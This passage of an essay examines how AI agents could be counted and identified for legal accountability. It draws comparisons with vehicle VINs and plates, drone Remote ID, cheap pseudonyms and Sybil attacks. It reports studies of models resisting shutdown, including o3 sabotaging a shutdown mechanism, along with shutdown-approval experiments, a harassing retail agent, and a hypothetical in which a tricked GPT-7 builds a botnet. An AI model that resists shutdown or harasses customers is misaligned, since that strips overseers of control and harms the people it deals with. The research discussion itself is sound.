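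Most people who deal with an agent will notice its character before they think about its account. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversation and leaves out what it is like to talk to a language model. Loi starts from this experience, in which regular users often read something and think it is "so Claude". He suggests they may be recognising a real pattern of behaviour that extends beyond a few favourite phrases, and compares this to recognising David Gilmour's guitar style in an unfamiliar solo. He proposes tests in which people rate texts that are new to them, with the branding and familiar phrases removed, but doesn't claim to know how the tests would turn out.

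Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't identify the writer. A person can parody Claude, another model can imitate it, and Claude can be instructed to write differently. A customer who recognises the style has a weak clue about the model and none about the retailer. The false accusations against Anthropic after Rob Pike received an unwanted email show how easily people can blame the wrong party, even when the name on a message is accurate.

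Personas may be more informative to someone who can see inside the model. Loi describes research by Chen and colleagues, who compared a model's internal activity when it displayed a trait, such as flattery, with its activity when it displayed the opposite. The difference gave them a "persona vector", a direction in that activity that helps predict when the trait is about to appear. They could strengthen or weaken the trait by pushing the activity along or against that direction.

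Beckmann and Butlin use such findings to propose two further ways of counting. Under the first, each stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps the same persona is one individual. Under the second, an individual consists of all the stretches, in any conversation, in which the same model has that persona. If twelve of the retailer's 200 copies have slipped into a manipulative persona, the second method groups those twelve together, and the model provider would want to find and fix that group. Both proposals require personas to be fairly distinct and stable inside the model, and Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for this as preliminary. The provider would also need to examine internal activity that customers, platforms and courts ordinarily cannot see.

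### Agents as groups with shared goals

Arbel and colleagues want a thick identity for AI agents so that penalties can apply to agents directly. That identity depends on the last of the seven candidates. They would treat as one agent any collection of AI processes that pursues the same coherent goals, no matter how many instances, models or accounts it includes.

Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents can respond to penalties because they already respond to obstacles and costs. If a software tool is unavailable, an agent looks for another, and if the hardware is slow, it may move the work to the cloud. A fine that makes a goal harder to reach is one more cost. An agent's goals also differ from anything its user or developer wrote down, because they emerge from the training data, two kinds of reward during training, the operator's instructions, the user's request and the circumstances.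 Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors, which may teach it only to avoid the living room.

A penalty works only if it affects the right agent. For example, Anna gets the blame whenever she or her identical twin, Betty, misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty.

Suppose instead that the twins share their aims completely, so each is satisfied if either gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can stay free to pursue their aims. She may also give Betty all her property before a court can take it. Punishing only one twin, even the guilty one, achieves nothing, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Treating the selfish twins that way would punish an innocent person. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must count agents according to how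 their goals fit together.

In a Brazilian paternity case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a DNA test could not establish which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

The devoted twins are a good model of what happens when an authority strikes off one of the retailer's copies and an identical replacement takes over. If both copies pursue the same goal, and the goal doesn't specify which of them must achieve it, removing one is hardly a penalty. So it matters a great deal whether AI agents treat their copies as themselves.

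Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that training can push a model either way. They fine-tuned five openly available models to describe "I" as the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Each description had 1,200 short training dialogues, which Hao and Ho filtered to exclude any statement of a wish or an intention. They then gave the models multiple-choice scenarios:

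| What the model learned to call "I" | Said an identical deployment was itself | Approved its own shutdown if an identical deployment took over | Approved its own shutdown if an unrelated one took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before this training) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Judging by these answers, the models trained to identify with their goal resemble the devoted twins, and those trained to identify with the instance resemble the selfish ones. Shutting down one copy would be a loss only to the second kind. A regulator couldn't tell which kind a model was from its name, because a fairly small amount of training turned the same models into either kind. But the models only answered questions about imaginary situations. They had no tools and took no actions, and Hao and Ho did not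 test whether the preferences would affect behaviour elsewhere.

Arbel and colleagues rely on earlier tests by Palisade Research in which models could interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction was to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The evidence is rather weak, since a change of wording can affect a model's answer for many reasons, but it is consistent with Hao and Ho's results.

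### Why shared goals are hard to find

Even if shared goals are the right boundary for deterrence, that boundary is hard to find. Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties, including copying and gradual replacement. Another is swarms, in which one agent starts many others and divides a task among them, so it is hard to tell where one bundle of beliefs and desires stops and the next begins. Agents running on different companies' models also cooperate, so neither the maker nor the model marks the boundary.

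Some instances exist for seconds and others for years, which makes it hard to write one rule for all of them. Investigators also have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, because even people with access to a model's weights understand very little of what they mean. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. For example, the retailer's polite copies and its abusive one may all be trying to prevent cancellations.

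Another objection is that penalties work on people because they frustrate desires, cause fear and hurt, whereas software has no such feelings, so penalising it makes sense only if an owner feels the penalty. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on feelings. They define an agent as anything that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results. If a penalty makes those results harder to reach, they argue, a competent agent will avoid the conduct that leads to it, whether or not the agent is conscious. They have built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal stakes and see how language models' choices shift.

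The reply is reasonable in principle, but the agent needs more than goals. It has to learn about the penalty in time to change course, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, and it has to have something to lose. The retailer's copy has neither savings nor a future. By the time a court fines it, the conversation will have been over for months, and the retailer will pay. The objection is therefore correct about most agents now in use. Arbel and colleagues would change this by giving groups of AIs a legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, that owns property it can lose.

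The seven candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Can an outsider observe it? | Does it survive an update? | What happens when someone copies it? | Does it predict behaviour? | Does it lead to a responsible party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rarely | No, if the numbers change | Still one agent | Broad tendencies | To the developer |
| System version | Only if labelled | Depends on how big a change counts | Still one version | Well, for faults that copies share | Usually to the author of the instructions |
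| Instance | Its messages, but not its boundaries | Disputed if the model changes | Each copy is a new agent | Well, but perhaps only for minutes | Only through records |
| Continuing deployment | Partly, by its public activity | Yes | Two agents with one past | Well, until its parts change | To whoever controls the machine or accounts |
| Account or key | Yes, where a service shows it | Yes | All copies can use it | Only through its past record | Yes, if someone checked the holder |
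| Persona | Yes | Sometimes | Copies and imitators share it | Manner more than conduct, without access to the model | No |
| Shared goals | No | Yes, if the goals do | Still one agent, if the copies share them | Best of all, if known | Not without other evidence |

The account and the persona are the easiest candidates for outsiders to observe, but they are also the easiest to change. An operator can open a new account in a few minutes and alter a persona with a sentence of instructions. Shared goals can persist through these changes, but they are the hardest to observe.

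### How many agents were in the house?

In Arbel and colleagues' story, almost every candidate definition of one agent gives a different count. Some of the seventeen copies measured the network's speed, while others consulted the GPT-based analysis service. The story also involves the Qwen agents, a mapping service called MeshBoost, and Amazon's Alexa, which ran the household's automation and coordinated with the others. The agent that nobody claims, which identified itself as a Claude, had approved one of the proposed connections.

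Counting weights gives at least three agents, Claude, GPT and Qwen, and perhaps one or two more depending on what Alexa and MeshBoost ran on. This count may merge the unclaimed Claude with the householder's eighteen, but the FBI wants to know whether it was one of them. Counting system versions might separate the Claudes that measured speeds from the ones that consulted the analysis service, if they had different instructions.

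Counting by instance gives well over twenty agents, eighteen of them the householder's Claudes. The unclaimed one was either among those or an additional one. This is the only count that isolates the agent that approved the connection. Chan and colleagues suggest that an instance's identifier could record which instance created it. With that record, the FBI could trace any of the seventeen copies back to the one on the householder's phone.

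Counting continuing deployments gives a much smaller number. If the seventeen copies reported back to one household assistant and then stopped, they were temporary parts of it, and the householder had two lasting agents, that assistant and Alexa. The analysis service and MeshBoost each had at least one more, which makes at least four in total. Counting accounts may also give about four, but could miss the Qwen agents, because anyone can run an open model without an account. Counting personas would treat the unclaimed agent as a Claude even if it were another program using the name.

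Counting agents by shared goals could give almost any answer. If everything in the story was trying to speed up the connection, there was one agent. If MeshBoost's AIs were using the household to extend their map, there were at least two. Arbel and colleagues also describe a darker version, in which a criminal tricks one instance of GPT-7 into building a network of hijacked home computers under cover of an "optimization" service. It starts fifteen Qwen agents to help, and they set a trap for an innocent Claude. In that version, the GPT and the Qwens would be one agent and the Claude would be their victim. The householder's logs might look much the same in either version.

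### Different purposes, different counts

Philosophers who study these questions are mostly looking for minds, and they disagree about where to look. Goldstein and Lederman look for units whose behaviour can be predicted well from a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Register wants to know what might be harmed or benefited, so looks for coherent desires or values. Jones and colleagues argue that the right way to count language models varies with the context. Beckmann and Butlin describe several approaches and allow that there may be no single correct answer.

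Investigators have an easier time, because they can count agents differently for each task, and no count has to identify a mind. To stop the messages, the customer needs someone to find the running instance or, if it keeps restarting, the deployment that restarts it. Repairing the fault requires identifying the version or the weights. Compensation requires finding an account that leads to the retailer. Shared goals matter for deterring an agent whose operator could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

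A sensible policy can fail if it treats the wrong unit as the agent. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models will act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues observe that the promise can reassure a model only if what is preserved shares the model's goals. If the relevant agent is a conversation or a group of instances, preserving the weights would not reassure it. They find a similar gap in California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of a model evading human control. The law doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion when millions of instances of the model are running.

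An identifier that linked these units could serve several purposes. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an identifier linked to information about the system, the user and earlier incidents. The retailer's customer could then report one instance, and an investigator with permission could trace it to the version and the account. They model this on an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane but can also lead to maintenance records for its systems and their parts.

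## What vehicle registration can and cannot teach

Road traffic systems already link an individual vehicle to its type, its maker and someone accountable for it, so people who want to identify AI agents often start with that model. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), drawing on an August workshop of researchers, companies and regulators, propose an identifier like a license plate, which would mean little by itself but which a registry could link to a person or company. On the roads, however, the plate is only one of four identifiers involved in an ordinary car journey.

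| Identifier | Who issues it | Who can read it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle identification number (VIN) | The manufacturer | Anyone who looks through the windscreen | Recalls, theft checks, the car's history |
| Number plate | A state or national licensing agency | Anyone who sees the car, though few people can get the name behind it | Tracing the car's keeper |
| Driver's licence | A licensing agency, after a test | Police, and anyone the driver shows it to | Permission to drive, which a court can take away |
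| Insurance policy | A private insurer | Police, other insurers, and the other party after a crash | Paying for harm |

Keeping the four apart has practical benefits. A court can ban a dangerous driver without taking the family's car off the road. The VIN stays the same when a car is sold, so the buyer can find out about an old safety defect. States differ on whether the plate should follow the car or the owner. In California it normally stays with the car, while in New York the seller removes it.

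Proposals for AI agents tend to combine these jobs. Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* describes a licensing body, modelled on Visa, that would verify a user's identity and issue a licence for an agent that can spend money. The body could trace the licence to the user, revoke it for fraud, and shut the agent down if someone hacked it. This combines the functions of a number plate, a driver's licence and part of an insurance policy. A company with 100,000 agents would not need a licence for each one. Instead, a single corporate licence would cover those that handled large transactions or negotiated with outsiders, which is closer to a taxi company's operating permit than to a driver's licence.

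### Reading a VIN

The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires every vehicle built for US roads to have a 17-character VIN, and no two vehicles made within a 60-year period may share one. The current rule, in eCFR's *Content requirements*, includes a worked example, which is 1G4AH59H45G118341 with its check digit added.

| Characters | Meaning | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1G4 | Manufacturer and vehicle type, here a Buick car from General Motors | Model provider |
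| AH59H | Model line, body, engine, seat belts and airbags, in the manufacturer's own code | System version |
| 4 | Check digit | A way to detect mistakes |
| 5 | Model year, 2005 | Date of the version |
| G | Factory | No close counterpart |
| 118341 | Serial number | Instance |

The copy of the retailer's agent that harassed the customer might similarly have the identifier P07-RET14-000163, where P07 is the model provider, RET14 is the fourteenth version of the retention agent and 000163 is the individual copy. Neither a VIN nor this identifier includes the operator. A VIN stays the same when the car is sold, so a separate record has to link it to the owner. An agent's identifier would need a similar record linking it to the retailer.

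To calculate the check digit, the manufacturer turns each letter into a number, multiplies every value by a weight for its position, and adds the results. In the example, the total is 411, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. If a clerk misreads the final 1 as a 7, the total becomes 423 and the remainder 5, which doesn't match the 4 in the VIN. The check digit catches copying errors but not fraud, because the formula is public and a forger can work out a valid digit for any number. An AI agent's identifier would need stronger protection against forgery.

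One company may build a lorry's chassis and another may add the body. The chassis maker assigns the VIN, and a company that alters a finished vehicle has to keep its original number. By analogy, the model provider would issue the agent's number, and the retailer would keep it after adding instructions and tools. But the retailer's instructions may be the whole cause of the harm, whereas a lorry's body seldom determines how it is driven. An agent's identifier therefore needs to lead to whoever wrote the instructions as well as to the model provider.

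The manufacturer must mark the VIN indelibly, which suits a description of an engine and a body but suits software less well. A driverless car can receive a new driving system overnight and keep its VIN. A number assigned to the retailer's agent at the start would go out of date just as easily unless it came with a dated list of changes.

Running out of identification numbers should be less of a problem for agents than for vehicles. In 2008 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration changed the VIN system to keep it usable for at least another 30 years (*Vehicle Identification Number Requirements*, 2008). An engineers' association had worried that manufacturer codes, in particular, would run out. Software can use much longer identifiers, but somebody would still have to decide which companies get a code.

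### How a recall uses individual numbers

One of the VIN's official purposes is to make recalls more accurate and efficient. Suppose a factory fits faulty seat belts for six weeks. The manufacturer identifies the VINs of the cars that left the factory in that period and reports the defect to NHTSA. It then uses state registration records to find the cars' current owners and writes to them. Dealers repair the cars for free and record the VIN of each one they fix, so the manufacturer knows which cars still have the fault.

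The fault affects a whole batch, but the repair has to reach each car separately because the cars are scattered among thousands of owners. The retailer, by contrast, can correct the instructions once, restart its 200 copies, and be confident that all of them have the correction. It doesn't need individual identifiers for this, although they would help it work out which customers the faulty copies had contacted.

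Recalls by individual number would be most useful for models that people download and run on their own machines. If such a model had a dangerous flaw, its developer would have no list of users to write to. But these users are also the hardest to register, since they can copy the model without involving anyone else.

### From the plate to a person

A number plate identifies a vehicle, and the licensing agency's record identifies someone connected with it. In Britain that person is the registered keeper, who may be neither the owner nor the driver. The police can get the keeper's name, and so can other people with a good enough reason. In the United States, the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 similarly limits who can obtain names from state records. A cyclist can read the plate of a car that cuts in front of her, but she can't use it to look up the driver's home address. The same arrangement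 would address some of Flanagan's worries about agents, because a shop could see that an agent was registered without learning whose it was.

A plate in a speed camera's photograph doesn't prove who was driving. One of the law's two main ways of dealing with this is to make the owner pay. New York's red-light camera law imposes a $50 penalty on the owner, whoever was driving, but adds no points to anyone's licence. A rental company can pass the penalty on to the renter by sending in the rental contract.

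The other is to make the keeper name the driver. Under section 172 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a keeper who fails to do so risks a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points, twice as many as a minor speeding offence usually brings. Keepers have a defence if they couldn't have identified the driver with reasonable diligence. A company must also show that it kept no record of who drove the vehicle and that this was reasonable. Two motorists argued that the duty to name the driver violated their right to silence, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected their case in 2007.

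These rules would work well in the retailer's case. Suppose the law made the company that registered an agent pay a small penalty for the agent's harassing messages, unless it named another company that controlled the agent. The customer wouldn't have to find out how the retailer, the marketing firm and the toolmaker had divided the work, and each company would have a reason to identify the next. A version of the rule for company cars would also make it risky for companies to keep no logs. But the penalties would have to be small, because the identifier alone would establish only who registered the agent. A court would still need evidence of who did what before awarding large damages.

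### Copied plates and drivers who flee

A criminal can defeat this system by copying the plate of a similar car, so that the fines go to an innocent keeper. Official counts of cloned plates are probably too low, since a licensing agency may learn about a clone only when that keeper disputes a penalty. Cameras can catch some clones, because the same car can't be in London and Glasgow ten minutes apart. This test would not work for an account shared by all 200 copies of the retailer's agent, because the account could properly be in use in many places at once.

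Even a genuine plate is useless if nobody reads it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, used federal data to estimate that the United States had 737,100 hit-and-run crashes in 2015. Such crashes killed 2,049 people in 2016. These figures include some drivers the police later caught, so they don't measure how many cases stayed unsolved. But they do show how often drivers still think it worth fleeing, after about a century of compulsory plates. Because plates don't always lead to the driver, many countries have funds that pay the victims of untraced drivers.

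### Cars that all drive alike

Penalizing human drivers individually makes sense because each one can behave differently, so banning one reckless driver makes everyone else somewhat safer. Driverless cars are much closer to the retailer's agents, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. This uniformity is an advantage when the software is good, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But the uniformity also makes penalizing individual cars rather pointless.

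Parking tickets show, on a small scale, that registration can identify who should pay for violations without ending them. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026. The fines came to $957,008. The plates led to a company that could pay, but the tickets continued, with 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in just over half of 2026. Waymo's national fleet was growing, so the totals don't show whether each car was parking better or worse. But at about $115 a ticket, a company could treat the fines as a running cost. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets came from one parking habit, according to the headline of CarScoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). One software change could probably have prevented most of them.

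Moving violations, such as ignoring a red light, were harder to deal with because there was no driver to cite. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), described this as a gap when the state announced new rules, the Miami Herald reported. Since 1 July 2026, a law known as AB 1777 has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice must include the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's plate number, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill.

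The officer can leave the notice where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept, hand it to a company representative, or send it to an address the company has given in advance. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the car's driving posed a danger to others. California therefore depends on the company to report its own offence, but the company has a strong reason to do so because it may lose its permit if it doesn't.

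A notice isn't a fine, and before the rules were finished, Land Line reported that critics complained AB 1777 didn't specify what would happen to a company that received one. The regulations now let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can also order companies to clear an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, a more reliable response than officials could get from human drivers.

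Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that on 11 November the California DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere and issued a recall that appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. Taking only the cars involved off the road would have left thousands of others likely to make the same mistake.

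A remedy for the whole fleet can still fail. In June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might enter closed freeway construction zones (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). Federal investigators are also examining whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

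Individual identifiers are useful even though the remedy applies to every car. If each complaint includes a plate number and a time, an investigator can tell whether 20 complaints concern one car with a broken sensor or 20 cars with the same software fault, and which violations came after an update. For the same reasons, complaints about the retailer's agent would be more informative if they included the copy's identifier.

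Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles who is responsible before a car goes on the road. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", takes general responsibility for keeping it driving safely and legally. The company must have a good reputation and enough money, and the regulator can fine it, order it to correct a fault or suspend the authorisation. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle require a separately licensed operator.

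The self-driving entity corresponds roughly to whoever designed the retailer's agent, and the operator to the retailer that runs it. Dividing responsibility this way for AI agents would help when a toolmaker sells the same agent to hundreds of businesses, because the toolmaker would have agreed in advance to take responsibility for the design. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how it will work in a serious dispute.

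Both schemes also benefit from involving few companies. According to a California Assembly analysis, thirty-six companies had permits to test self-driving cars in the state with a safety driver, and six could test without one. The DMV can know each of these companies individually, but it could not know every business that sets up an agent by filling in a template.

### Aircraft and drones

Chan and colleagues use aircraft tail numbers as a model for agent identifiers, but a register can be complete and still not reveal who is responsible. US law allows foreigners to register an aircraft through a trust. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked important information about 5,600 of the aircraft held this way, or 54%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020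 that the FAA still relied largely on information applicants gave about themselves. An agent registry that accepted any company name without checking it would have the same weakness.

The FAA's Remote ID rule is a closer match for software in one respect, because it requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifying number. They must also broadcast their position and the location of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA can connect the number to a name. People who fly for fun register once for all their drones, while each transmitter has its own serial number. The retailer could likewise register once and number its own copies, which would be much cheaper than registering 200 agents separately.

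Compliance with Remote ID was slow at first. The FAA delayed enforcement from September 2023 to March 2024, partly because some pilots couldn't get the equipment. In June 2024 the GAO reported that the police agencies it had contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building a system to give police registration data but had no timetable for releasing it. An officer who received a drone's number still needed to know whom to ask about it. The retailer's customer would have the same problem with an agent identifier if nobody had told her what it was for.

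### Where the comparison breaks

Vehicle registration works partly because cars are expensive. A driver who loses the right to use a car on the road still owns something worth thousands of dollars, and buying another car just to get a clean number isn't worth the money. The retailer loses almost nothing by replacing a copy of its agent, so the usefulness of an agent's identifier depends on what else the retailer loses when it loses the identifier.

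Cars are also physical objects. A crash leaves paint, broken glass and witnesses, and the police can tow the car away and examine it later. A deleted instance of an AI agent leaves only the records that somebody chose to keep. An impounded car can't hurt anyone, but seizing a computer that ran one copy of an agent doesn't stop a copy running elsewhere.

A more basic difference is that agents, unlike cars, can be copied and merged. A factory builds and numbers each car separately, so a VIN has no field for a parent. Hadfield and colleagues want an identification system for agents to track their ancestry. They also want it to work for agents that last "20 milliseconds or 20 years".

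A car is in one jurisdiction at a time, and the local authorities can usually take action against it. Even so, California's order to Waymo applied only in California, and the company chose to stop freeway trips elsewhere. By contrast, the retailer, its messaging platform, its model provider and its customer could be in four different countries. A registry in one country might have no power over the parties in the other three, and a dishonest operator could choose the country with the weakest rules.

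Finally, a police officer can see that a car has no plate and pull it over. An agent without an identifier may look like any other customer, since some agent products present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The businesses that agents depend on, rather than the police, would have to stop unidentified agents. A messaging platform, for example, could refuse to let them send thousands of messages, but it would need a way to tell that they were agents, and the customers it turned away might go to a competitor.

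An individual identifier would have limits even without these differences. A Waymo car is expensive, easy to find and impossible to copy in seconds, but penalising one car doesn't change the software in the other 4,487. Similarly, even if an agent were as expensive to replace as a car, deregistering one copy would not change how the retailer's other copies behaved.

The lessons that carry over best come from how the law treats companies that run many vehicles. A regulator could require the retailer to register once, number the copies of its agent, keep a record of what each one did, and answer for all of them unless it could name another company that was in control. The regulator could then restrict the retailer's permission to run the faulty version, as California did with Waymo's freeway trips. That would work on a retailer that wanted to stay in business under its own name, but a dishonest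 one could register under another name and run the same agent, unless registering again cost more than the retailer gained from it.

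## Making an identifier matter when a new agent can be started

Even a perfect system of agent identifiers wouldn't stop an operator from replacing a banned agent. Suppose nobody can forge an identifier, every messaging platform requires one, and every complaint reaches the right record. If a regulator bans the copy that harassed the customer, the retailer can still start an identical one. The next customer is then slightly worse off than without the ban, because the new copy's record has no complaints to warn her.

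Even an honest business may start a new copy of its agent for every conversation, so an identifier can go out of use before the first complaint about it arrives. Whether a ban deters an operator depends on how much the operator would lose by abandoning one agent identifier and starting again under a new one.

### What a restart would have to cost

Let *g* be the operator's gain from one harmful act, *p* the chance that someone detects the act and takes the identifier away, and *L* the cost of replacing the identifier. The operator loses *p* × *L* per act on average, so the threat of losing the identifier deters the act only if *L* is greater than *g*/*p*.

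Say the retailer keeps an extra $5 each time its agent pesters a customer into staying for another month, and one in ten of these customers complains successfully, so the agent loses its identifier. To make pestering unprofitable, replacing the identifier must cost more than $50. If a new identifier costs two cents, the retailer gains $5 each time and loses a fifth of a cent on average. If it also had to leave a $500 deposit that it would forfeit with the identifier, its average loss would be $50, and pestering would no longer pay.

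The $500 deposit works only if the copies misbehave one at a time. If all 200 pester a customer before anyone reacts, the retailer gains $1,000. At least one complaint will almost certainly succeed, but the retailer can lose its deposit only once, so it still nets $500.

A deposit could grow with the number of copies in two ways. Each copy could have its own deposit, which the retailer loses only if that copy is at fault. Or the retailer could pay a larger sum for the whole group and lose all of it after one proven complaint. The table shows the smallest deposit that would remove the profit in each case.

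| Copies acting at once | Total gain | Does a single $500 deposit deter? | Total needed with separate deposits | Total needed with one shared deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | Yes | $50 | $50 |
| 10 | $50 | Yes | $500 | $77 |
| 100 | $500 | No, it roughly breaks even | $5,000 | $500 |
| 200 | $1,000 | No | $10,000 | $1,000 |

For a large group, the shared deposit is much smaller than the separate deposits combined, because the chance that at least one copy gets caught approaches 100% as the group grows. But honest operators lose more when investigators make mistakes. Suppose investigators condemn one innocent copy in 1,000. An honest retailer with 200 copies would have an 18% chance of losing its $1,000 shared deposit, for an average loss of $181. With separate $50 deposits, its average loss would be $10.

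Separate deposits also tie up money, because complaints arrive late and each deposit must be held until the time for complaints has passed. If the retailer starts 200 new copies a day and customers have 30 days to complain, it needs deposits for 6,000 copies at any time. At $50 each, that comes to $300,000, which is a large sum for a company that sends subscription reminders.

The formula assumes that the operator weighs gains against losses. A careless retailer may not know that its agent is pestering anyone, although the risk of losing money could persuade it to check. The formula also depends on the retailer's gain and doesn't account for the customer's harm, so a deposit large enough to deter the retailer could still be far too small to compensate the customer.

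### Why newcomers have to pay

Economists studied easily replaced identities long before companies sold AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) is about online forums and marketplaces where anyone could return under a new name. In one case, a woman told false stories about herself in an eating-disorder chat group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another.

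In their model, newcomers replace a fixed share of a large population in every round. Players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters get nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can change names for free, and nobody can tell a returning cheater from a real newcomer. Players also occasionally cheat by accident.

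If names were permanent, a mild rule would keep almost everyone honest: cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round, and cooperate with everyone else. The rule fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, collect the extra point and come back as a newcomer whom everybody trusts. Threatening to stop all cooperation after a single offence would also fail in a large population, because someone makes a mistake in almost every round and cooperation would soon end.

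Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this because they will soon be established themselves. A player who cheats and changes names is treated as a newcomer again. If a tenth of the population leaves each round, established players need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time for this to work.

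The dues lower the average payoff from 1 under full cooperation to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), where *α* is the share of players who leave each round. That is a loss of about 5% when a tenth leave and 14% when a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when the population is large, mistakes are rare and *α* is below 0.3. Honest newcomers have to bear this loss because they look exactly like returning cheats.

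People already impose such dues informally. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and people trading cards for the game Magic expected the trader without a reputation to send first. A marketplace could likewise make unknown agents pay in advance.

How much distrust of newcomers would burden honest agents depends on who counts as a newcomer. If every copy does, nearly all of the retailer's agents will be newcomers all the time, and the marketplace will distrust the good ones as much as the bad. If the marketplace looks at the operator instead, new agents from a retailer that has traded there for years won't be treated as newcomers.

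Friedman and Resnick preferred a different remedy, once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary would check who each person was and certify one pseudonym for them in each setting, such as a marketplace. Cryptography would prevent even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belonged to whom. Players could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust those names, so honest players would choose the permanent kind. The scheme suits people better than companies, since one owner can set up several companies and ask for a pseudonym for each.

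### One operator posing as many

An operator can also use many identities at once, as the retailer would if it presented its 200 copies as the agents of 200 unrelated businesses. This is called a Sybil attack, after Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur studied whether members of a computer network could tell from messages alone that two names belonged to two different parties. He assumed that every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption, which makes the task easier than it would be on a real network.

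The only direct way to test whether identities belong to different parties is to set them a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving many computational puzzles at once. This limits the attack but doesn't stop it, because a party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as 50 members. If the tests happen at different times, it can pass as any number of members by reusing the same machine.

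Letting accepted members vouch for new ones also fails. If a new member needs ten others to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted names can get as many more accepted as it likes. Even an attacker with the minimum computing power can exploit members who don't coordinate their tests. In a network of 1,000 honest members, it can present a different name to each group of ten and get 100 names accepted.

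Douceur concluded that a large network needs a central authority to tell its members apart. Without one, members would need nearly equal resources, would all have to test everybody simultaneously, and would have to require more members to vouch for an identity than there were faulty or dishonest members. He thought these conditions unrealistic at scale. Some networks rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a network that treats each internet address as a separate member depends on whoever hands out the addresses.

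Testing AI agents before admitting them would have the same weakness. All 200 of the retailer's copies could pass a test of competence or good behavior, and the results would not show that one company ran them.

### Ratings for a few cents

Public agent registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls, have tested this in practice. The best-known standard for them, ERC-8004, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It lets anyone register an agent and almost anyone rate one. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October.

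Most of these identities may not belong to working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 173,000 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description and a listed service.

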